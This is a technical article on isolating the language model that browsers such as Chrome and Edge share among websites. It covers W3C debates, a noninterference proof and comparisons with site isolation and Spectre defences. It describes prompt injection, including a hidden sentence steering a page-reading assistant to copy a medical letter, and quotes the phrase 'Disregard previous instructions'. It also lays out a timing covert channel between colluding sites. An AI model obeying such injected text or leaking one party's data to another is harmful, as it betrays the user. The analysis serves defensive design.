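# Isolating a device's shared AI model from untrusted websites

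## Origins, user agents and the AI models that websites can use

Some web browsers now contain a language model that runs on the user's computer. Websites can send it text and get answers without a cloud service, and the browser keeps one copy of the model for all of them. Isolating the model means preventing websites from using it to affect other websites or the user.

A patient has two tabs open on a laptop. In one, a clinic's website uses the browser's model to summarise a specialist's letter. In the other, a recipe website found through a search uses the same model to sort readers' comments. The people behind the recipe site may be careless or hostile, and the patient cannot tell. Could their code find out what the letter contains, or even just whether the clinic's site has used the model? Could it change the summary the patient reads? If the browser also has an assistant that reads pages,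 could a sentence hidden in a recipe make the assistant open the clinic's tab and copy the letter out?

Browsers share the model because models are large. The one that Chrome installs is 4.27 GB, according to *The Browser Is Now an AI Runtime* by the security company TrendAI. The Chrome engineer Reilly Grant described the alternative in the discussion of Bogadi's *Intent to Ship* (2026), the Chrome team's request for approval to release its interface to the model. Each developer would have users download another large model, using more bandwidth, disk space and memory. Microsoft likewise says that its Edge browser downloads its model once, when a website first needs it, and that all websites share it.

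### Origins and the same-origin policy

Browsers already restrict which pages can access each other's content, based on each page's origin. The origin is the combination of scheme, host name and port in the page's address. If the clinic's letter is at `https://main.example.com/letters/42`, the scheme is `https`, the host name is `main.example.com`, and the port is 443, the default for `https` when the address omits it. The path, `/letters/42`, isn't part of the origin, so clinic pages whose addresses differ only in the path share one origin. Changing `https` to `http`, or adding `:8443` after the host name, gives a different origin.

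The same-origin policy is the browser rule that stops scripts of one origin from reading or changing another origin's content, so code on the recipe site cannot read the letter even though both pages are open in the same browser. A script may still send certain requests to another origin's server, but the browser withholds the reply unless that server allows the script to read it.

A site is wider than an origin because it includes all the origins under one registrable domain, such as `example.com`. The difference affects access to the model. In an example from Google's *The Prompt API* (2025), a page at `https://main.example.com` embeds a frame, a page within the page, from `https://cross-origin.example.com`. Although both belong to the same site, Chrome blocks the frame from using the model until the outer page allows it with the attribute `allow="language-model"`. Browsers usually separate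 operating-system processes by site, a practice called site isolation.

### The browser's duty to its user

A user agent is software that acts for a person on the web, usually a browser. *Web User Agents* (2026), a draft from the architecture group of W3C, the web's main standards body, also counts generative AI systems that summarise websites, help people navigate them or act on a user's behalf. By that definition, an assistant in a browser has the same duties as the browser.

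The draft lists these duties as protection, honesty and loyalty. Under protection, the duty relevant to a shared model, user agents must prevent malicious code on a site from modifying the user's computer or accessing other origins. W3C names sandboxing, memory-safe languages and security teams as ways to do this. In the example of the two tabs, the browser would have to stop the recipe site from reaching the letter through the model, just as it must stop the site from reaching it through a script. This reading extends a general rule to a new case, because the draft doesn't discuss models that websites share. The rule is also not binding, since W3C has not endorsed the draft and asks people to cite it only as work in progress.

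The duty covers only what a browser can feasibly avoid. According to the draft, a browser fails its user if it sends the same identifying cookie to frames on unrelated websites, because it could feasibly avoid doing so. Revealing a stable network address is not a violation, because browsers currently cannot avoid it. A similar distinction will probably apply to leaks from a shared model. A browser can easily give each website a separate conversation, but it cannot easily hide that the computer has slowed down.

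One requirement is that visiting a page must not by itself let the page change the user's computer, for instance by installing software. The shared model fits this awkwardly, because a website's first call to it can start a download of several gigabytes. According to MDN's *Prompt API*, part of a reference work for web developers, a page can start a conversation with the model only if the user has just interacted with the page. A click anywhere on the page is enough, though few people who click on a page mean to approve a download.

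### Prompts, weights, context, sessions and the KV cache

A prompt is what someone gives a model to respond to, mostly text but sometimes images or sound. Domenic Denicola, who helped design Chrome's interface, explains on domenic.me that developers have largely settled on structuring prompts as a series of messages, each with the role "system", "user" or "assistant". System messages contain standing instructions, and assistant messages contain the model's side of the conversation.

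A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that turn a prompt into an answer. Phi-4-mini, the model in Edge, has 4 billion of them, according to Microsoft (2026). Answering a prompt doesn't change the weights, so the recipe site's prompts leave no trace in them. The weights change when the browser's maker replaces them. According to Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome*, Chrome checks for a new version each time it starts, downloads any new version in the background and swaps it in.

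The context is the text a model uses to produce an answer: its instructions, the earlier prompts and its own earlier replies. Its length is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each model has a limit. When a new prompt would exceed the limit, Chrome drops the oldest pairs of prompt and reply until the new one fits, but it never drops the system message. Because the model's weights are fixed, text from one website can change the answers another website gets mainly by entering the other website's context.

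A session is one conversation with a model, with its own context, and many sessions can run on one set of weights. A page's code opens a session, sends prompts to it and destroys it when finished. The code can also clone a session, but Google and Microsoft describe cloning differently. Google calls the clone a fork of the conversation that preserves its context. Microsoft recommends cloning as a way to start again with the same settings but without the earlier exchanges. A developer who relied on Microsoft's description to clear one customer's text before serving the next could leave that text in the new session's context in Chrome.

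The KV cache saves the model from processing earlier text again. For every token, each layer of the model computes two lists of numbers, a "key" and a "value", which the model uses when processing later tokens. The software stores these lists, so at each step it computes them only for the new token. The cache grows with the length of the context. Because it is derived from the text, a cache that outlives its session retains information about what somebody wrote. Chrome's interface is designed to encourage reuse of the cache within a session. Denicola writes that developers can supply messages before the user asks anything, and that clones can reuse the cached messages in several branches of a conversation.

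### Three routes from a website's text to a model

**The browser's own programming interface.** A programming interface, or API, is a set of functions that a page's code can call. With the Prompt API, the website writes the whole prompt, including the messages marked "user", so those messages may contain nothing the user typed. The page can also write the model's replies. One of Google's examples opens a session with a question about the capital of Italy and a ready-made reply from the "assistant". This lets a page resume a stored conversation, but a page could also use it to supply a conversation that never took place.

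The Summarizer, Writer and Rewriter APIs give the website less freedom. The site supplies a text and picks from fixed options, such as a headline or a list of key points for a summary, or a formal or casual tone for a piece of writing. The browser turns these into instructions for the model. The text itself can still mislead the model, and Denicola acknowledged that Chrome had problems summarising passages that contained lines like "Disregard previous instructions". Getting a model to follow instructions in text it was only supposed to process is called prompt injection. In all four APIs, the answer goes back to the page that made the call, so a line injected through a reader's comment on the recipe site spoils the recipe site's own result.

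**A model server on the user's machine** is a program, such as Ollama, that some people install to run models. It listens for requests at an address on the computer, typically `localhost` followed by a port number, and is meant for other programs on the machine. A web page can try to send requests to the same address. If one gets through, the website has written the entire prompt, as with the Prompt API, but the browser does not supply the model or manage its sessions. The server also probably falls outside W3C's definition of a user agent, because it does not visit websites on anyone's behalf.

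**An assistant that reads the page.** Here the user writes the request, the assistant's maker writes the standing instructions, and the software adds text from one or more pages. The website sends no request to the model, but its text ends up in the same context as the user's. Punto Informatico's *Firefox, l'AI di Mistral arriva in Smart Window (ma l'Italia aspetta)* reports that Smart Window, an assistant Mozilla is testing in Firefox, analyses the contents of open tabs. The clinic's letter and the recipe could then end up in the same conversation. Separate sessions for separate websites would prevent this. The assistant answers the user or, in an agentic browser, clicks and types using the user's own sign-ins. The model often runs on a remote server. Qwen 3 235B, one of the models offered in Smart Window, is far too large for an ordinary laptop.

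### What the browsers offer at the end of 2026

Only the browser's own programming interface depends on what the browser makers choose to release to websites, and they have chosen differently.

| Browser | On-device language model for websites | On by default for web pages | In preview or trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | Gemini Nano | Prompt API, Summarizer | Writer, Rewriter |
| Edge | Phi-4-mini | Summarizer | Prompt API, Writer, Rewriter |
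| Firefox | None | None | Local model runtime in the Nightly test version |
| Safari | None | None | None |

On 5 May 2026 Google (2026) announced the Prompt API as one of the main features of Chrome 148, which was then rolling out to users. Some users had received an early release in late April, according to the discussion of Bogadi's message. Browser extensions had been able to use the Prompt API since version 138. *Built-in AI APIs* (Klepper, 2024), a status page that Google has kept up to date, lists the same version numbers and lists the Summarizer as released to web pages in version 138. The Prompt API works only in Chrome on desktop computers and some Chromebooks. The device needs 22 GB of free storage and either a graphics processor with more than 4 GB of memory or 16 GB of RAM with at least four processor cores.

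The model Chrome uses is less settled than the table suggests. Google's documentation names Gemini Nano, but PiunikaWeb (2026) reported in June that a newer model, Gemma 4, was coming to Chrome's built-in AI. Google (2026) has also introduced a very small model, Gemma 197M, that can power the Summarizer on less powerful devices. Denicola wrote earlier that a single model powered the Prompt, Summarizer, Writer and Rewriter APIs, but that may no longer be true on every computer.

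Edge was supposed to follow Chrome with its own model. But on 4 May, Alex Russell of the Edge team replied to Bogadi's message, saying that Edge would switch off the Prompt API for the time being because he doubted that websites built around one model would work with another. In June, Microsoft still offered the API only in Edge's test versions, where it was also previewing Aion-1.0-Instruct, a smaller model for computers that cannot run Phi-4-mini.

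Mozilla opposes the Prompt API. CyberInsider reported that Mozilla engineer Jake Archibald argued that developers will tune their prompts to the quirks of one model until their websites work badly with any other. Archibald also objected that developers must accept Google's policy on prohibited uses, which bans some legal content. Minutes from W3C (2026) summarize Mozilla's broader worries as "calcifying" around a single model and a lack of model neutrality. Firefox can run models locally, a feature that *Your browser could run AI locally* (Shivam, 2026) describes as an experiment open to testers.

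WebKit, the engine inside Safari, had given no opinion when Chrome's team sought approval in April. WebKit's lead, Maciej Stachowiak of Apple, later raised the same fear of calcification and asked what Google would do if that happened. Rick Byers of Google answered that Chrome could deliberately break websites' dependence on one model's quirks, and that keeping AI off the web would drive people towards closed apps. MDN now lists two browser vendors as opposed. Their published objections are about compatibility and who controls the model, and barely address whether one website could reach another through it.

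Some websites can nonetheless use Apple's model on a Mac through Opera's browser. On 27 October 2026 Opera released an early version of WebAI, a proposed standard that gives web pages access to Google's Gemma or, on Macs, to Apple's on-device model. According to Mediasat's *Opera adds WebAI, letting websites run AI models locally* (2026), the user has to turn the feature on and then approve each website, much as with a webcam. Chrome shows no such prompt, so in the example of the two tabs, its user would not have had to decide whether the recipe site could use a model.

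## What the isolation requirement says

Chrome lets a website use the model without asking the user, so the user's protection depends on what information can pass through the model from one party to another. Tom Jones (2024) proposed a rule about this in October 2024, in a threat model (a list of possible attacks on a system and the defences against them) for a W3C community group. Anyone can join a community group, and its documents are not W3C standards.

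Jones's rule, headed "AI Isolation", has two parts, referred to below as the no-contact rule and the no-effect rule. Under the no-contact rule, a browser that hosts pages from sites the user does not fully trust may use only "AI that has no interaction with the device holder". Under the no-effect rule, the prompts that one site enters must not affect the holder or the holder's dealings with any other site. "Holder" seems to mean the person using the device, because Jones mentions its owner separately. On a work laptop, the owner would be the employer.

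A model can satisfy either the no-contact rule or the no-effect rule while breaking the other, though Jones joins them with the word "Specifically", as if the second only spelled out the first. Suppose the user never touches a model that keeps one long conversation for all websites. It satisfies the no-contact rule, but the recipe site's prompts can affect the clinic's summary. If the user instead chats every day with a model that gives each party a separate session, that breaks the no-contact rule even though no site's prompts affect any other party.

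The reason for the no-contact rule appears elsewhere in the document. The Rewriter API's designers intended to forbid any use of information about the user that a site had not supplied. In *AI in the Browser*, Jones objected that the browser controls neither the model nor what the user has told it in other programs. Jones had in mind a model that is separate software on the device, which the browser merely uses. Chrome downloads and manages its own copy of the model, and much of the later argument depended on this difference.

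### Noninterference

*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) gives "no effect" a precise meaning. It describes a computer as a machine with a state. Users issue commands that change the state, and a function called *out* gives what each user can see in each state. If *w* is a sequence of commands from all the users, P_G(*w*) is what remains after deleting every command from a group of users *G*. The group *G* does not interfere with a user outside *G* if that user's output is the same after *w* as after P_G(*w*), for every possible *w*.

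Their example is a file that does not exist at the start. If other people's commands to create, write or delete the file do not interfere with a user, the system will always report to that user that the file does not exist, whatever the others have done.

Goguen and Meseguer also give a version that deletes only certain commands of the group. This version suits the web better because two websites can interact legitimately. The clinic may embed a map from another site and send it messages, and a rule about the model shouldn't forbid that. So the test deletes only site A's calls to the model.

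One adjustment is necessary. The 1982 machine gives a definite output, while a language model picks its words partly at random and can answer the same prompt differently each time. The comparison therefore has to be between probabilities. For every possible set of answers to site B:

P(answers to B, with A's calls) = P(answers to B, without A's calls)

If this equation holds, site B cannot learn anything about site A's prompts from the answers B receives, and site A cannot alter those answers. The clinic needs the equation to hold when it is site A, so that its letter stays secret from the recipe site, and when it is site B, so that the recipe site cannot tamper with its summary.

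Rushby (1982), in *Proof of Separability*, described isolation as a requirement that each user of a shared computer should see the same behaviour as on a machine reserved for that user alone. In a browser, this means each website should get the answers it would have got from a private copy of the model, even though the computer stores only one copy.

### Why fixed weights and separate contexts are enough for the text

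The model's answer is a fixed function f(W, c, z) of its weights W, the context c, and the random numbers z that the software draws when it picks words. The context is everything in the session so far, including the new prompt. The same W, c and z always give the same answer.

The same afternoon could happen in two ways, with site A's calls to the model or without them. Site B runs the same code and learns the same things from other sources in both cases.

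Site B's first answer is f(W, c₁, z₁). The weights W are the same on both afternoons, because prompts don't change them. The context c₁ is the same, because only site B wrote it. The random numbers z₁ are fresh, meaning the software draws them from the same distribution whatever site A did. So the first answer has the same distribution on both afternoons.

Site B's second context consists of c₁, the first answer and a new prompt, which site B's code may choose based on that answer. This context has the same distribution on both afternoons, so the second answer does too. The same argument applies to every later answer. If both afternoons also had the same random draws, the answers would match word for word, as in Goguen and Meseguer's original definition.

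The proof is short because the assumptions do the work, and each of them can fail:

- W would depend on site A if the browser trained the model on what sites send, which the designers of Chrome's APIs forbid.
- The context would depend on site A if two sites shared a session, or if the software added notes from earlier sessions to new ones.
- The random numbers would depend on site A if all sites drew from one predictable sequence. Site A's calls would use up the first few numbers, and site B could work out from its own answers how many were gone.
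- The procedure f must not vary with the load on the computer. If a browser switched to a smaller model when it was busy, site A's calls could change the wording of site B's answers.

The same argument applies to the user's own conversations with the model. Site B's answers depend only on W, B's context and fresh randomness, so what the user typed in another session doesn't affect them.

### An example with a secret word

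Suppose the clinic (site A) sends the model a letter containing the line "The password for the test results is heron." A minute later, the recipe site (site B) prompts the model for the last password it received.

If both sites share a context, that context includes the clinic's letter when the model answers the recipe site. Suppose the model then replies "heron" nine times in ten. If the clinic had sent nothing, the model would have to make up a password, and might produce "heron" once in 10,000 tries. A reply of "heron" is therefore 9,000 times more likely if the clinic sent the word than if it didn't, so after a single question the recipe site can be nearly certain that the clinic sent it.

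With separate contexts, the recipe site has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting "heron" whether or not the clinic sent the letter, so that reply isn't evidence either way. Asking 10,000 times wouldn't help, because the expected number of "heron" replies is one in both cases.

However, the formula f(W, c, z) covers only the text of an answer, and a website can also measure how long the answer took. Suppose the model handles one prompt at a time and needs eight seconds for the letter. A question from the recipe site that normally takes half a second has to wait. The recipe site learns that somebody else is using the model, and perhaps roughly how long their text is, but it doesn't learn the word.

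Two cooperating sites could still pass the word "heron" through the model's response times, even while the equation for the text holds. Five bits, each a yes or a no, are enough to identify one letter of the alphabet, so "heron" takes 25 bits. Site A keeps the model busy for ten seconds to signal a yes and leaves it idle for ten seconds to signal a no. Site B reads each bit by timing its own short prompts, and receives the whole word in a little over four minutes.

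Whether this breaks noninterference depends on what counts as output. Goguen and Meseguer assume that their function *out* contains all the information that the system gives to users, and they leave aside anything users learn in other ways. The shared model meets the requirement if *out* contains only the text, but not if it also contains the time the text arrives. It also fails if *out* includes whether the model is available, because one site's first call may start the download of the model, and another site may then find it on the device, or find it busy and get no answer. The proof doesn't cover such cases, because it assumes that f runs and returns something.

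Alongside the isolation rule, Jones recommends limiting the power that any one origin can use, particularly on battery-powered devices. Such a limit would slow signalling between cooperating sites but wouldn't stop it.

### Three flows, and whether the no-contact rule is needed

With sites and the user as the parties, a browser has three kinds of flow through the model to block.

| From | To | Example of a breach |
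|---|---|---|
| One site | Another site | The clinic's letter shows up in an answer to the recipe site |
| A site | The user | The recipe site's prompts change what the model later tells the user in the user's own session |
| The user | A site | The recipe site gets the model to reveal what the user told it in another program |

The isolation requirement does not restrict ordinary use of a page. The recipe site may show its visitors an answer from the model, and a visitor may type a question into the site. But a conversation that belongs to someone else must make no difference.

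Jones's no-effect rule covers two of these flows, from site to site and from site to user, but not the flow from user to site. Suppose a model has learned its user's tastes from years of email. Jones warns that a website could ask such a model for a page layout suited to the user, try several variants and deduce the user's preferences without asking for consent. This satisfies the no-effect rule, because the site's prompts have changed nothing for anybody, but the site has learned private information about the user. The no-contact rule would prevent this, because a model that never interacts with the user would have nothing to reveal.

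A direct ban on the flow from user to site closes the same gap with fewer drawbacks. Once a browser blocks all three flows, the no-contact rule adds no further protection for the text of answers. Under that rule, a browser that offers the user its own AI features might also need a second model of several gigabytes for websites. Read literally, the rule even forbids a site from passing the user's question to the model and showing the reply, which is the normal use, because that is arguably an interaction with the holder.

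The no-contact rule is still useful where the browser can't verify the separation. A browser that manages its own model can check that the weights are fixed and that every session starts empty, but one that uses the operating system's model has to trust the operating system's maker on both points. In May 2025, a member of W3C's Technical Architecture Group, which reviews proposed web features, asked how to keep information from leaking between origins. According to the group's minutes, another member replied that the Chrome team avoided the operating system's model partly because it might put all inputs into a common context that ignored origins.

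The same minutes contain an example from August 2025. A member had used Apple's AI features in an input field and later found the text in the history of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, which can tailor its answers to what it has learned about a person. One colleague thought this was a bug, while another thought it might be a feature, since people may want ChatGPT to keep a record. But if the text in such a field comes from a website, the website can influence what the chatbot later tells the user. It is safer to keep untrusted sites away from such a model entirely until its maker can show that the sessions are separate.

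### Which models the rule is meant for

W3C's security interest group adopted Jones's document in February 2025. The call for adoption described it as an editor's draft, a status that does not imply endorsement by W3C, and nobody objected.

A discussion of the document had suggested that it covered only models that change over time in response to the user's behaviour. On 1 April, Jeffrey Yasskin (2025) of Google objected that this would mean the threat model did not apply to most reasonable ways of giving websites access to AI. He asked whether the rest of the group had understood the scope that way when it adopted the document.

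The objection is sound. Chrome's Gemini Nano and Edge's Phi-4-mini don't learn from the prompts they answer, so the narrow scope would leave out the models that websites can use today. Fixed weights are also only one of the conditions for isolation. A browser could mix up two sites' contexts without changing any weights, and the delays in the secret-word example come from a model that never learns. The narrow scope does fit the no-contact rule, which is mainly useful for models that have adapted to their user.

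A month later Yasskin (2025) complained that nobody had made progress on correcting the document's "incorrect factual claims". In a separate comment, he asked for a clear scope statement before the group adopted anything further based on a document. Simone Onofri (2025) of W3C answered that he was waiting to hear from Jones. In June Onofri opened a work item that split the subject into four scenarios: programming interfaces for websites, AI inside the browser (such as extensions), agents that operate a browser, and agents that deal with websites through protocols. Jones's text covered only the programming interfaces.

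After spending some time on Chrome's Gemini Nano, Jones (2025) decided to rework the threat model. Jones wrote that the difference was where the AI engine runs. Microsoft's Copilot can run inside or outside the browser, and Jones wasn't sure whether one threat model could cover both. Jones in effect conceded much of Yasskin's point, because Jones's original argument assumed that the browser had no control over the model. In September, Onofri (2025) began a separate threat model for agentic browsers.

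### The architecture group's review

In May 2025, Denicola asked the Technical Architecture Group to review the Prompt API. On 7 August, Cáceres (2025) announced that the group would close its review of the Summarizer, Writer and Rewriter APIs without a result and follow up in the Prompt API review, since the APIs had such similar properties.

The members disagreed about how strict to be. According to the minutes of a meeting on 18 August, one member said that the proposal clearly forbade saving the user's data. Another saw good reasons for a browser to keep a log for the user, except in private browsing. The first then suggested that saving was acceptable as long as it did not affect the model's operation in ways that might affect privacy. That condition is close to noninterference. A log on the disk is harmless to other sites if nothing from it gets into W or into another session's context.

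On 26 August Marcos Cáceres (2025) posted the group's review. Under the heading "Threat model missing", it listed prompt injection, history leakage and "cross-origin contamination" as concerns that the proposal did not clearly address. The group also doubted that a browser could enforce the ban on training, because the prompt might go to a service that keeps data, or the user might have tuned the model beforehand.

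Denicola (2025) replied within the hour that the review was full of inaccuracies. Denicola said that the privacy section written for the Writing Assistance APIs, which include the Summarizer, covered both history leakage and contamination between origins. A browser could enforce the ban by giving the model only the data the developer had asked it to use, and it retained no prompts. Denicola also pointed out that the review quoted passages that did not exist in the proposal, and suggested that a language model had written them. The group's minutes of 11 August had already included a note that the draft looked like ChatGPT's work. On 27 August Lola (2025) withdrew the review and apologised on the group's behalf that it had not been thorough and accurate.

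Denicola was right about contamination between sites in a browser that manages its own model, as Chrome does. Such a browser meets the proof's conditions if it keeps no prompts and opens a new context for each session. The review's stronger point was that a browser that passes prompts to someone else's model cannot guarantee those conditions merely by promising not to feed data into the model.

Denicola's answer on prompt injection was less convincing. He first wrote that it was not a concern because the developer, rather than the user, prompts the model. He later changed this to say that the API offers no way for uncontrolled web content to inject prompts into a developer's session. But a developer who asks the model to summarize readers' comments puts uncontrolled content into the session, although this does not break the isolation between sites.

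The group tried again in November, but Cáceres (2025) reported that its members could not reach consensus on a resolution, and listed their concerns instead. More specific concerns had replaced the general complaint about cross-origin contamination, including that two sites could identify a user by watching the progress of the model's download, and that a site's choice of languages might expose a user's browsing history.

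Another concern was that a site could use the user's computing resources for its own work or, if the model ran in the cloud, use up part of a subscription the user pays for. Denicola had pointed to the specification's section on runtime security, but Cáceres noted that it covers interference between parallel uses of the API, not this sort of exploitation. The equation for answers doesn't rule it out either, because a site can use a lot of computation without changing the text anyone else gets.

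Chrome went ahead with the release without the group's agreement. Bogadi's April 2026 request listed the review's status as "Issues addressed". Rick Byers, one of the people who had to approve the request, replied that the group's feedback had become 14 issues in the specification's repository, all still open, and that the review formally lacked consensus. Byers considered many of them inherent risks that Chrome should take and learn from. The Chrome team then sorted the issues and identified three that it had to fix before release. Byers accepted that it had fixed them and approved the request.

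The follow-ups in May 2026 dealt with other matters. The approvers asked the Chrome team for public tests of how well different models work with the same websites. In response to the architecture group's feedback, W3C's machine learning community group agreed to try out named settings for how creative a model should be. The Prompt API's specification still refers browser makers to the privacy and security sections that Denicola had cited on separation between sites.

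## Script sandboxes and separate processes compared with isolating a model

Long before browsers offered websites a model, they had to run code from websites that don't trust each other. Only some of the methods they use for this carry over to a shared model.

### How a browser confines a hostile page

Suppose the recipe site's page contains code written to steal the clinic's letter from the other tab. The code has to get past the script engine, the operating system's restrictions, the separation of sites into processes and the separation of stored data.

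**The script engine** runs the page's JavaScript. On its own, JavaScript can only compute, because the language's standard, published by a committee called TC39, includes no way to read outside data or output a result. The browser supplies functions for that, such as reading cookies, opening windows or responding to mouse clicks. If the browser has no function for listing the files on the disk, a script can't list them. Where a function could reach another page, the browser first applies the same-origin policy, so the recipe site's request for the text in the clinic's tab fails.

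This works only as long as the engine has no exploitable bugs, and script engines have many. To run scripts quickly, an engine translates them into machine code while the page is open. JavaScript requires a check that every access to a list stays within the list, but the engine omits the check where it has calculated that the access must be safe. If the calculation is wrong, the script can read and write memory that it should never reach. *Mohabi* (Sharma, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reports that the translation makes Firefox run scripts 3.5 to 7 times faster. Switching it off would therefore make scripts much slower, and it wouldn't have prevented 5 of the 12 exploits in Chrome's engine in 2025.

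Some engines therefore have their own sandbox inside the process. V8, Chrome's engine, lets a hijacked script write only to a reserved region of memory. Sharma and colleagues say attackers have often bypassed such sandboxes. They built a stricter one for Firefox, which slows a standard browser benchmark by 24%. Neither sandbox restricts reading. V8's developers assume that an attacker can read the rest of the process's memory, and Sharma and colleagues rely on the process containing no other site's secrets.

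**The operating system** restricts the renderer process in which the engine runs. Chromium's *Sandbox*, a design document from the open-source project behind Chrome, explains how this works on Windows. The designers treat a renderer as malicious once it accepts any outside input. Windows gives the renderer a token, a record of its permissions, that lets it open almost no files. The renderer also can't start other programs or use the clipboard. When it needs a resource, the browser process checks the request against a policy and, if the policy allows it, opens the resource and passes it on.

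These restrictions have gaps. Some memory sticks use a file system without permissions, so the token doesn't protect them, and a bug in Windows could let a renderer escape. Windows can also cap the processor time and memory that a renderer uses, but Chromium doesn't use this option. Most importantly, the restrictions protect the computer from the page, but not the clinic's page from the recipe site's if both are in the same process.

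**Site isolation** puts pages and frames from different sites in different processes. The browser process locks each renderer process to one site. If a clinic's page embeds a map from another site, the map runs in a separate process even though both appear in one tab. The page and the map can still exchange messages, which pass through the browser process on their way from one renderer to the other.

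The browser process doesn't trust a renderer's claims about its own identity. If the renderer locked to the recipe site requests the clinic's cookies, the browser process denies the request and can shut the renderer down, because a working renderer would never make that request. The browser also filters network responses. Without this filter, the recipe page could request the clinic's letter as an image. No image would appear, but the letter would be in the recipe site's process. Chrome therefore withholds other sites' HTML, XML and JSON files if it can confirm that they match their labeled types.

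**The storage key** separates the data that websites leave on the computer. Browsers used to label this data by origin alone, so a map company whose frame appeared on both the clinic's and the recipe site's pages could store an identifier on one and read it on the other. According to Google's *Storage Partitioning*, Chrome has used a label with three parts since version 115:

- the origin of the frame
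- the top-level site, meaning the site in the address bar
- a yes-or-no value, the "ancestor bit", for whether a page from another site lies between the frame and the top.

The map now has separate storage on each site. The ancestor bit matters if the clinic's page embeds an advertiser's frame that embeds a page from the clinic. That inner page has the same origin and top-level site as the clinic's own frames, but Chrome gives it separate storage because the advertiser could trick the user into clicking on something in it. A proposed change to the web's storage standard, which Anne van Kesteren reviewed in July 2025, defines the key with the same three parts.

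### Why Spectre made separate processes necessary

Google had been working on site isolation for years, mainly to limit the damage from bugs in the renderer. The Spectre attacks, published in 2018, made it urgent, because they let a script read its process's memory even if the browser has no bugs at all. A typical attack goes like this:

1. The script contains a check of the form "if this position is inside the list, read the item there". It runs the check many times with valid positions.
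2. The processor saves time by guessing how checks will turn out, and it starts to guess "inside".
3. The script now supplies a position far outside the list, where the memory holds one character of somebody else's text. Before the check is finished, the processor reads the character and uses its value to choose which of 256 places in memory to load next.
4. The check fails and the processor discards the result. But the place it loaded is still in the processor's cache, a small, fast store of recently used memory.
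5. The script times how long it takes to read each of the 256 places. The fastest one gives away the character.

The script engine worked correctly throughout, since the check failed as it should. *Site Isolation* (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019) compares three ways to respond. Browsers first made their clocks less precise, rounding to 20 microseconds or even a millisecond, but scripts can build their own clocks or amplify the timing difference until a coarse clock shows it. Browser makers also changed the engines to produce machine code that avoided dangerous guesses. This slowed some programs by up to 15%, and researchers kept finding new variants.

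The third response was to assume that the attack works and keep anything worth stealing out of its reach. Each process has its own range of memory addresses, so no position the recipe site's code asks for, even one far outside its list, leads to the clinic's letter. Mozilla came to the same conclusion. When it began introducing site isolation in Firefox, its engineer Anny Gakhokidze called process separation the only way to get the necessary protection, according to The Hacker News (2021). Some related attacks read from other processes or from the core of the operating system, and browsers depend on processor and operating system makers to stop those.

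Site isolation increased Chrome's memory use by a smaller proportion than its number of renderer processes. Reis and colleagues measured both in October 2018 among people using Chrome on Windows, where the median user had six sites open. The median number of renderer processes rose from 4.4 to 6.2, but each did less work, and the median renderer's memory fell from 87.2 MB to 42.3 MB. The browser's total memory use rose by 9 to 13%, with the median going from 610 MB to 685 MB.

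Chromium's *Site Isolation* gives a later figure of 3 to 5% memory overhead for Chrome 77 on Android, where Chrome isolated only sites that users log in to. Even now, Android phones with less than about 2 GB of memory get no site isolation, according to Chromium's *Process Model and Site Isolation*. Google has therefore accepted weaker separation on those phones to avoid even a modest memory overhead.

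Chrome's team received nine reports of ways around the same-origin policy in the six months before it introduced site isolation on desktop computers, and two in the six months after. Site isolation would have stopped both of the later ones. These numbers are small, and attackers can still target what site isolation doesn't cover. Chrome still allows images and media from other sites into a page's process because so many pages embed them, and Reis and colleagues counted 14 bugs that let a page steal them.

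### The layers side by side

| Layer | What it separates | What may cross | Who enforces it | What the attacker is assumed to control | How failure looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script engine | Scripts from the computer and from other origins' pages | Calls to functions the browser offers | The engine, inside the renderer process | The script | A script reads or changes memory outside its own data |
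| Operating-system sandbox | A renderer from files, devices and other programs | Requests that the browser process approves | Operating system and browser process | All the code in the renderer | A web page installs software or reads the user's files |
| Site isolation | Different sites' pages | Messages through the browser process, and embedded images, media and scripts | Operating system and browser process | All the code in the renderer, or the ability to read all its memory | One site obtains another's pages, cookies or passwords |
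| Storage key | One origin's data under different top-level sites | Messages that pages deliberately send each other | The browser | Frames on many sites | A company recognises the same person on unrelated sites |
| Separate model sessions | Each session's context and KV cache | A session's own prompts and answers | The browser and the software that runs the model | The full text of its own prompts | A normal-looking answer that contains, or depends on, another party's text |

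Separating sites has the same purpose in the last row as in the others. W3C's threat model for the whole web platform includes the principle that origins stay isolated unless the platform defines a controlled way for them to communicate. An AI model that mixed two sites' contexts would let them communicate in an uncontrolled way.

Isolating a model is in one respect easier than isolating a script, because a website that uses the Prompt API sends text and runs none of its own code in the model's process. It therefore can't carry out the steps of the Spectre attack there. A separate process also causes less delay for a model. Sharma and colleagues ruled out giving Firefox's script engine its own process because the engine and the rest of the page call each other so often that messages between processes would be far too slow. A model receives one prompt and may spend seconds on the answer, so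 a few messages between processes add no noticeable delay.

The enforcement may be weaker, though. If one process runs the model for everybody, all the contexts share an address space, as pages from different sites often did before 2018, and only the model software's bookkeeping keeps them apart. An attacker who took over that process would get every open session, including the clinic's letter. Plain text probably offers few ways to take over the process, but prompts can also include images and sound, which the software has to decode. W3C describes media libraries as a common target, and browsers already run some of them in separate processes for this reason.

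Failures are also harder to notice with a model. The browser process can detect a hijacked renderer that requests another site's cookies, because no working renderer would send that request. If the clinic's letter leaks into the recipe site's context, the model still produces fluent text, so developers need tests to find such leaks. V8's developers have a special build in which a test program can corrupt memory inside the sandbox, and they check whether the damage spreads outside it. A browser maker could similarly plant a secret word in one session and inspect the exact tokens that the software passes to the model for another. This is a better test than asking the model for the word, because a model can have text in its context without repeating it.

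The browser could use the storage key to label any session data it keeps. Suppose the map company's frame could resume a saved session, and the browser labelled that session only by the map company's origin. The frame could save information in the session on the clinic's page and retrieve it on the recipe site's page. Labelling sessions with all three parts of the storage key would keep them separate. Labelling the model's weights the same way would require another download for every label, which is why the presence of a downloaded model can be common to several sites.

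Labels by origin are limited, however, because Chrome usually separates processes by site. `main.example.com` and `cross-origin.example.com` can share a renderer, so an attacker who hijacked it through one of them could probably use the other's sessions too. Chromium has a setting that gives every origin its own process, but it is off by default.

### Code makes requests, while a prompt changes the model's

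A sandbox can limit what code does without analyzing the code. However clever or obscure the recipe site's code is, it has to send a request to get the clinic's cookies, and the browser process can identify which renderer sent the request. Chromium's sandbox is designed to provide hard guarantees about what code can do, whatever its inputs are.

A prompt changes what the model writes but doesn't request anything from the browser. The software around the model determines what that output can do. JavaScript is similar, since it can only compute until a browser supplies functions for doing anything else. The reasoning behind sandboxes holds for the Prompt API because answers go only to the page that sent the prompt, so the model has no authority that a hostile prompt could misuse.

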